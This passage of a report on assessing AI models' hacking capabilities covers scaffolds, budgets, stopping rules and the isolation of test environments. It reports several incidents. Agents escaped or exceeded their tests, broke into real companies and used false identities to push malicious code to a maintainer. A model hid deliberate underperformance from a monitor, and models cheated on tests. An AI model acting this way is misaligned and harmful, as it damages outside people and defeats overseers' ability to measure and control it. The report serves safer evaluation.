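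The attacks with ARTEX don't prove that it makes models more skilled. CISA states that these frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* likewise attributes the frameworks' results to persistence and the number of attempts. A framework could therefore score no higher than a coding agent on a set of single targets and still enable more harm, because one person can run it against hundreds of organisations. A test that records only whether each attack succeeded wouldn't measure this difference in scale.

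Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, notes that the frameworks currently trade stealth for speed. Tests on undefended ranges don't capture this loss of stealth.

### Objections to the standard

An assessor can choose the best free framework by measured performance. This answers the objection that "the best free framework" will in practice mean the one with the longest list of tools, which would be a bad way to choose because extra tools hardly changed CyberStrikeAI's score.

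Many frameworks are also unreliable. In about 57% of attempts at a challenge based on a public flaw, the frameworks that Peng and colleagues ran linked the target to the right CVE entry but failed to build a working attack. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. A bad framework can make a capable model look harmless, so replacing a good in-house scaffold with a popular public one would be a mistake. The only drawback of adding the public one as a further test is the extra money and time, as long as the assessor keeps the higher result.

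The most serious objection is that a plain coding agent may already be a stronger baseline than the attack frameworks. Few frameworks beat the coding agents in Peng and colleagues' test, and RAND needed only Claude Code. Anyone can get a coding agent too, so this doesn't refute the standard, but it does mean that the standard should first require a good coding agent with enough budget, rather than a collection of attack frameworks.

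Coding agents alone aren't a sufficient baseline, though. CTFSOLVER, the best free framework in that test, clearly outscored both of them. Commercial coding agents may also refuse the task, as Claude Code did in the ARTEMIS study.

### Keeping the baseline current

An assessor can't test every public framework, but could keep a short list, such as two coding agents and two or three attack frameworks that have done well in independent comparisons. Running one of the coding agents both with and without a tool-protocol server would show whether the extra tools help.

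Testing against fixed versions is hard because projects disappear. ARTEX's author closed the project in October 2026. The security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and withdrew it in November, although The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) notes that independent copies remained available. Such copies may differ from the original. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor. Assessors therefore need to store a checked copy of each framework and record its version along with the model, settings and budget.

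Assessors also need to contain the attack frameworks they run. In October 2026, a researcher was running benchmarks with ARTEX when the agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. The agent obtained customer data, which the researcher later deleted. An assessor who runs an unfamiliar attack framework with a frontier model should expect this kind of failure and isolate the test network from other systems.

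ARTEX went from release to withdrawal in under 11 weeks, so an annual review could have missed it. Quarterly reruns, with an extra one when an important framework appears, seem more realistic. The reruns should include older models that people can still use, since their assessments are the ones that go out of date. Keeping one scaffold unchanged throughout would help to separate improvements in models, which show up when a new model runs in the old scaffold, from improvements in scaffolds, which show up when an old model runs in a new one.

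BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) shows that frequent updates are feasible, at least for models. Version 2.0 has 100 private web targets and results for 31 configurations. As of 25 November 2026, the best configuration had solved 22 targets, which leaves plenty of room to detect improvement. A public scaffold baseline would need to version its targets in the same way, because a change in the targets can otherwise look like a change in capability.

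Reporting the best result from several scaffolds tends to overstate performance, because the top score is partly luck. If three scaffolds each solve a given task with 50% probability, and each gets one attempt at the same 20 tasks, the highest of their three scores will average almost 60%. The exaggeration grows with more scaffolds. An assessor can avoid it by using the first round only to pick the winner, then running the winner again and reporting the second score. Publishing the other scores would let readers see whether the result depends on one unusual scaffold.

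Running the tests may cost less than reading the results. Peng and colleagues spent a little over $2,500 on all their experiments, which used more than 10 billion tokens, though mostly on an inexpensive model. But more than 15 researchers then spent four months reading over 1,500 logs. A team that wants to rerun its baseline every quarter can't put that much work into each run. It would have to rely on automatic checks of success and read logs only when results are surprising, especially when a normally strong model fails.

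## Choosing tools and agent structures for a capability assessment

A free coding agent or attack framework is a reasonable minimum for an assessment, but the assessor must also decide which other set-ups to try, how much computation to give them and when to stop. In 2026, developers and institutes made these decisions very differently and often didn't publish them. A small, planned set of comparisons is probably better than a long list of scaffolds, because even a small set is expensive and its results are less certain than they look.

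### What assessors disclosed in 2026

The first announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking did not describe the scaffold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, described most of it. For the tests on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI ran Astra in its standard coding agent, Codex, with web access, the target's source code, common research tools such as debuggers, and up to 64 sub-agents. Experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them suggest ideas or steer the search.

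Astra's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours in total.

Much of the evidence for OpenAI's highest cyber rating therefore came from a general coding agent that could create its own team. OpenAI doesn't report how many sub-agents Astra started, or whether it would have succeeded without them, so the result is no evidence for or against using teams.

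OpenAI gives fewer details about its automated tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and SRE-Bench measures whether it can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The table compares the published details of these tests with those of some other assessments.

| Assessment | Scaffold | Budget | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
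| OpenAI, browser | Codex with up to 64 sub-agents | 41 hours used | Not stated |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | Not stated | Not stated | 5 per flaw |
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Not stated | Token cap, no time limit | Not stated |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | Not stated | Not stated | 1 and 4 |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI, The Last Ones | One agent in a plain loop | Up to 100 million tokens | 10 |
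| Anthropic, search of OpenBSD | Claude Code | Just under $20,000 in total | About 1,000 |

The missing details make some results hard to reconcile. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular tested the same model on 226 challenges against real software and hardware, and reports that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular may have used harder targets, a stricter definition of "hardened", a weaker scaffold or a smaller budget, but its published account doesn't include enough information to tell.

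Anthropic's documents differ in how much they disclose about the agent setup. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the model using "an agentic harness with minimal human steering" to find new flaws, which could be almost any scaffold. Carlini and colleagues' article on the same model describes the prompt, the container and how the agents divided up the files, so another team could repeat the search.

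In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on hacking. A ranking like this depends on whether the scaffold suited all the models equally well.

### What the frameworks require

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it can either develop working zero-day attacks of every severity on many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. These definitions don't specify a scaffold or a budget. OpenAI says it tried various prompts and scaffolds where relevant, but that fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal more capability.

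Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) similarly aims to test a model with the scaffolding people are likely to build around it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat more specific. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting computation, scaffolding and tools, and to at least match what the relevant attackers could do. The code doesn't set a token budget or a number of attempts, so two companies could comply while running very different tests.

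Under the code, companies should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define what that means in practice. These evaluators usually have limited time and technical information. When AISI studied how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra, it ran out of time to test the model as an agent. In long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing, which makes it harder to find out why a run failed.

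Companies share their models with Britain's AISI voluntarily, since it has no legal power to make them do so (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, Kelly described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let AISI test its new models (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, but without guaranteed access it can't count on having months to test each model. The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August, is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

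### A graded set of comparisons

An assessor with limited time could use four set-ups, all running on the same model and attacking the same targets.

| Set-up | What it adds to the assessment |
|---|---|
| Plain agent with a command line | A baseline |
| The same agent with specialist tools | The effect of the tools |
| A planner with sub-agents and the same tools | The effect of the structure |
| The best public system | A check that the assessor's own designs aren't too weak |

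Most published studies lack the comparison between the second and third set-ups. It requires the sub-agents to have the same tools, documents and hints as the single agent. The assessor should also turn off delegation in the first two set-ups, or at least record how many agents ran, because a coding agent may start its own team.

The assessor should run each set-up at several budgets, using the same budgets for every set-up. A budget in dollars is the simplest to apply, provided that it covers every model call, including those by planners, evaluators and summarisers. The assessor should also report running time, since a cheaper system may be slower. Success tends to grow with the logarithm of the tokens used, so multiplying the budget at each step is more informative than adding a fixed amount.

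Reporting only the number of attempts can hide large differences in computation. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens, so its lead might have been larger at equal token budgets.

For a release decision, it makes sense to first test the set-up that seems strongest, at the largest budget. If that run crosses the danger threshold, the decision doesn't need to wait for the other set-ups, though they are still useful for finding out why the run succeeded and for comparing models.

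### What the comparisons would cost

Suppose an assessor tests two agent structures with two sets of tools at three budgets, and runs each combination 12 times, for a total of 144 runs. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so at that price the whole test would cost about $24,200. Testing ten structures instead of two would take 720 runs and cost about $121,000.

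These figures assume an average cost of $168 per run, but the actual average depends on the budgets tested. If the three budgets were $42, $168 and $672 and every run used its whole budget, 144 runs would cost about $42,300. Runs that succeed early cost less, while failed runs usually use the whole budget, so a weak model can cost more to test than a strong one.

The assessor can save some money by running only the largest budget and recording how much each run has spent when it succeeds. A run that succeeded after $100 would count as a failure at $42 and a success at $168. This would need 48 runs and cost at most $32,300. The method works only if the agent doesn't know its budget, since an agent that knew it had only $42 might choose a quicker approach. It also gives fewer independent runs, so the results are less precise.

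Time may be a tighter limit than money. If each run took 15.4 hours, the Zero Energy median, 144 runs would take about 2,200 hours. An institute with access to a model for only three days would need to run about 31 copies of the network at once to finish them, or about 154 to test ten structures. It would also have to build and check the ten scaffolds beforehand.

Even 144 runs can detect only fairly large effects. If both structures succeed about half the time, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points when the assessor pools all 72 runs of each. For two individual combinations with 12 runs each, the margin is about 40 points. The test could therefore show that a team was much better overall, but probably not that it helped only at the largest budget.

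Pooling also assumes that the runs are representative of the conditions the assessor wants to learn about. Seventy-two attempts at one network can measure performance on that network quite well, but a different agent structure may work better on another network. Testing six networks twice each is usually more useful than testing one network 12 times, unless the assessor wants to know how reliable the model is on one particular attack.

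### What a run of failures can rule out

As in the pass@k formula, a model that succeeds with probability p in each independent attempt fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or 26%. The assessor therefore can't rule out that the model succeeds about one time in four.

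| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Cost at $168 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 12 | 22% | $2,016 |
| 17 | 16% | $2,856 |
| 59 | 5% | $9,912 |
| 299 | 1% | $50,232 |

Low success rates matter because an attacker may be able to try many times. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a three in four chance of failing all ten runs of a test, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This calculation is a worse guide to risk on a defended network, where earlier failures might raise an alarm.

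Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely when the model succeeds in some of them. For example, GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in two of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. GPT-5.4 failed all ten of its attempts. Its true rate could still be higher than GPT-5.5's, although its lower scores on other tests make this unlikely.

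More runs don't help if every run has the same defect, such as a missing tool or a prompt that omits part of the task. They might not help with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, either. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities. The experiment didn't test whether Astra would choose to do this without being told to.

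### When to stop adding effort

Success and failure call for different stopping rules. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success conclusively shows a capability, at least in the setting tested. One clear success on a task that defines the threshold can therefore be enough to stop searching for better scaffolds.

The assessor must first check that the success is genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Even without cheating, a model can solve a different problem from the one intended. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then remembered a different flaw and used that instead. To catch this, ExploitGym has another agent judge whether each attack used the intended flaw. Either flaw would serve an attacker, but success with a remembered one is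 poor evidence that the model can attack software it has never seen.

After a failure, it makes sense to repair broken tools and cut-off prompts first, because they can affect every later result, and then to try a larger budget. New agent structures should come last because they take the most work to build, and the evidence that they help is less consistent than the evidence for good tools, working memory and enough computation.

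The assessor can stop raising the budget when doubling it again adds little to the score, or when the cost exceeds what the relevant attackers could pay. A small criminal group could easily pay $168 per attempt, and many groups could afford a $20,000 search. A state could spend much more. If the score is still rising when the assessor runs out of money, the assessor should report that, because the budget limited the final score.

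When testing agent structures, it is reasonable to stop after two substantially different designs in a row have failed to improve on the best one. Luck can hide an improvement in 12 runs, so assessors should give the two best designs a second round of runs before giving up on either. They should write down such rules in advance, because someone who can stop at any time may be tempted to stop when the result is convenient.

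Evaluators can also concentrate runs where they are most useful. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates have become precise or stable. If a model has failed an easy task 20 times, a 21st attempt is probably unnecessary, while a task it solves occasionally may require many more.

### Leaving a margin for later improvement

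Even a careful assessment is likely to underestimate what people will later do with the model, so the company needs to act before the measured score reaches the danger threshold. How early it must act depends on how much scaffolds are likely to improve by the next assessment.

One way to estimate this is to use past improvements. Better tools, planning and memory raised PentestGPT v2's score on the XBOW challenges from 54% to 85% without changing the model. The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, rose nearly fivefold, from about 1.2 to 5.7.

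Suppose the danger threshold is a 50% chance of completing a certain network attack, or odds of 1 to 1. If a future scaffold could multiply the odds by five, a model that now has odds of 1 to 5, a success rate of 17%, would reach the threshold. The company should therefore act at 17% instead of 50%. Ten failures in a row wouldn't be enough to rule out a 17% success rate, but 17 would be.

The factor of five is only illustrative. It comes from short challenges and started from a plain agent. An assessor who already uses a good scaffold has less room for improvement and could justify a smaller margin. But a model with downloadable weights needs a larger one, because its developer can't withdraw it.

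AISI found that the leading open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a closed model's result in its best scaffold roughly predicts what attackers could do with open models, without any safeguards, about half a year later.

OpenAI used a different kind of margin for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model was "Critical". It did not firmly conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, but in the meantime it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out makes uncertainty a reason for more caution, whereas waiting for a proven success would reward a company for testing weakly.

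In OpenAI's biological tests, safety training made Astra refuse many questions, so OpenAI also calculated a more cautious score that counted every refusal as correct. On one set of 60 questions, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. An assessor who can't get a version of the model without safeguards could do the same for hacking tasks, though the score may be too high to be useful if the model refuses most of them.

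### The strongest system or a standard one

Assessors disagree about whether to test a model in the strongest system they can build or in a fixed, standard one. The case for the strongest system is that underestimating a model's danger is worse than overestimating it. If a simple scaffold misses a dangerous ability, the company may release the model with safeguards that are too weak, whereas an elaborate scaffold that reveals an ability few attackers could use has probably only made the company too careful.

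The case for a standard system is that it keeps models comparable. If each team built its own strongest system, a well-funded developer could make its model look more dangerous than a rival's by putting in more effort, and a developer that wanted a low score could put in less. Common methods also help international co-operation. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on best practice in July.

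Standards are hard to keep stable, though. Between the assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench and updated the software that ran it, which slightly raised the scores. It also replaced the public grader for another benchmark because the grader couldn't reliably identify the cause of a crash. It retired CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag challenges because recent models had nearly exhausted them. Each change was reasonable, but together they make it hard to compare Astra with models from even a year earlier without rerunning the older models.

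Using the same scaffold for every model can be unfair, because the scaffold may suit one company's models better than another's. Evaluators can standardise the targets, tools and budget, but test each model in both the common scaffold and its developer's own coding agent. If the ranking differs between the two, readers know not to rely on it.

Assessments that inform decisions about release and safeguards should prioritize the strongest plausible system. A scaffold that contains a complete attack written by experts falls outside that limit, because its results mostly reflect the experts' skill. The plain agent in the graded test can serve as the standard, and it adds relatively little to the cost. An institute that can afford only one set-up should probably choose a good coding agent with a large budget, which other institutes can easily copy.

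### The cost of live internet access

Giving agents more realistic conditions can put other people at risk. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as an attacker would, and it had switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations.

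In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. This implies that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected, or 21%, compared with one of 35 with Sol, or 3%. These percentages are weak evidence of how the two models would behave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent: most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. Still, if 8% of runs went wrong in the 144-run test described above, about 12 would be affected.

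AISI had deliberately given the agents network access, so they hadn't broken out of their test environment. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) was surprised that the network was unrestricted and thought the attacks were an entirely predictable result. AISI says the same settings had been common among evaluators, and that it didn't revisit the risk quickly enough as models improved.

Other mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders. No system monitored the evaluation itself, so the activity had been going on for three days when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

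An assessor can't rely on a model to detect where a test ends. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that the website it was using was probably "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, so it is unclear whether it understood that its targets were real.

After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It was ready to resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Earlier in July, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks as a result.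 Anthropic also stopped its external cyber tests after incidents of its own, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

### Isolation and the accuracy of the test

Poor isolation can also distort the measurements. One of AISI's agents left messages and accounts on the internet that agents in later runs found and used. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work in isolation had pooled their work and achieved more than they could alone. If this happens, a "single agent" is part of a team, and 12 runs are not 12 independent trials, so the formula for a run of failures doesn't apply. Comparing one agent with a planner and its sub-agents also isn't meaningful.

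OpenAI has since moved the training and evaluation of its frontier models into offline environments, then used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in those environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate. Ordinary isolation may therefore be inadequate for testing a strong hacking model.

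An offline test may understate what an agent could do for an attacker, because the agent can't look anything up or download a missing program. Assessors can reduce this effect by installing a wide range of tools and storing copies of documentation inside the test environment. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, and the model still found previously unknown flaws, so isolation doesn't prevent a demanding assessment.

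### Guidance on test environments

AISI drew three lessons for evaluators, and by October it had acted on all of them. First, evaluators must now justify giving a model internet access and control that access more tightly. Second, monitoring must run during the evaluation and be able to block an action before it takes effect. Third, test designers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could reach, and check that the intended solution works.

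Anthropic made a similar change. Its new classifier looks for signs that a model is trying to leave the test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. According to Captain Compliance, the system can block the action, end the task and alert a person.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber security agency, published guidance for this kind of testing on 12 November 2026. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* applies to tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and to tests with reduced safeguards. Its main recommendations for testers are to:

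- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- give it as few permissions as possible, with short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke
- rehearse emergency shutdowns, so that operators know they can isolate systems or stop a test
- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of earlier incidents

ASD also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Recent results on GPT-6 Astra support this advice because they show that a model can behave well in one test and badly in another. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

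In earlier advice on AI agents in general, ASD (2026) recommended overlapping layers of protection, detailed logs, and increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows. A graded assessment can likewise start with the plain agent on the smallest budget, running on an isolated network. The team with the most tools and the largest budget starts only after staff have read the earlier logs and confirmed that the monitoring and the shutdown procedure work. This order conflicts somewhat with testing the strongest set-up first, but a few short trial runs with each new model should be enough to check the controls without a long delay to the main result.
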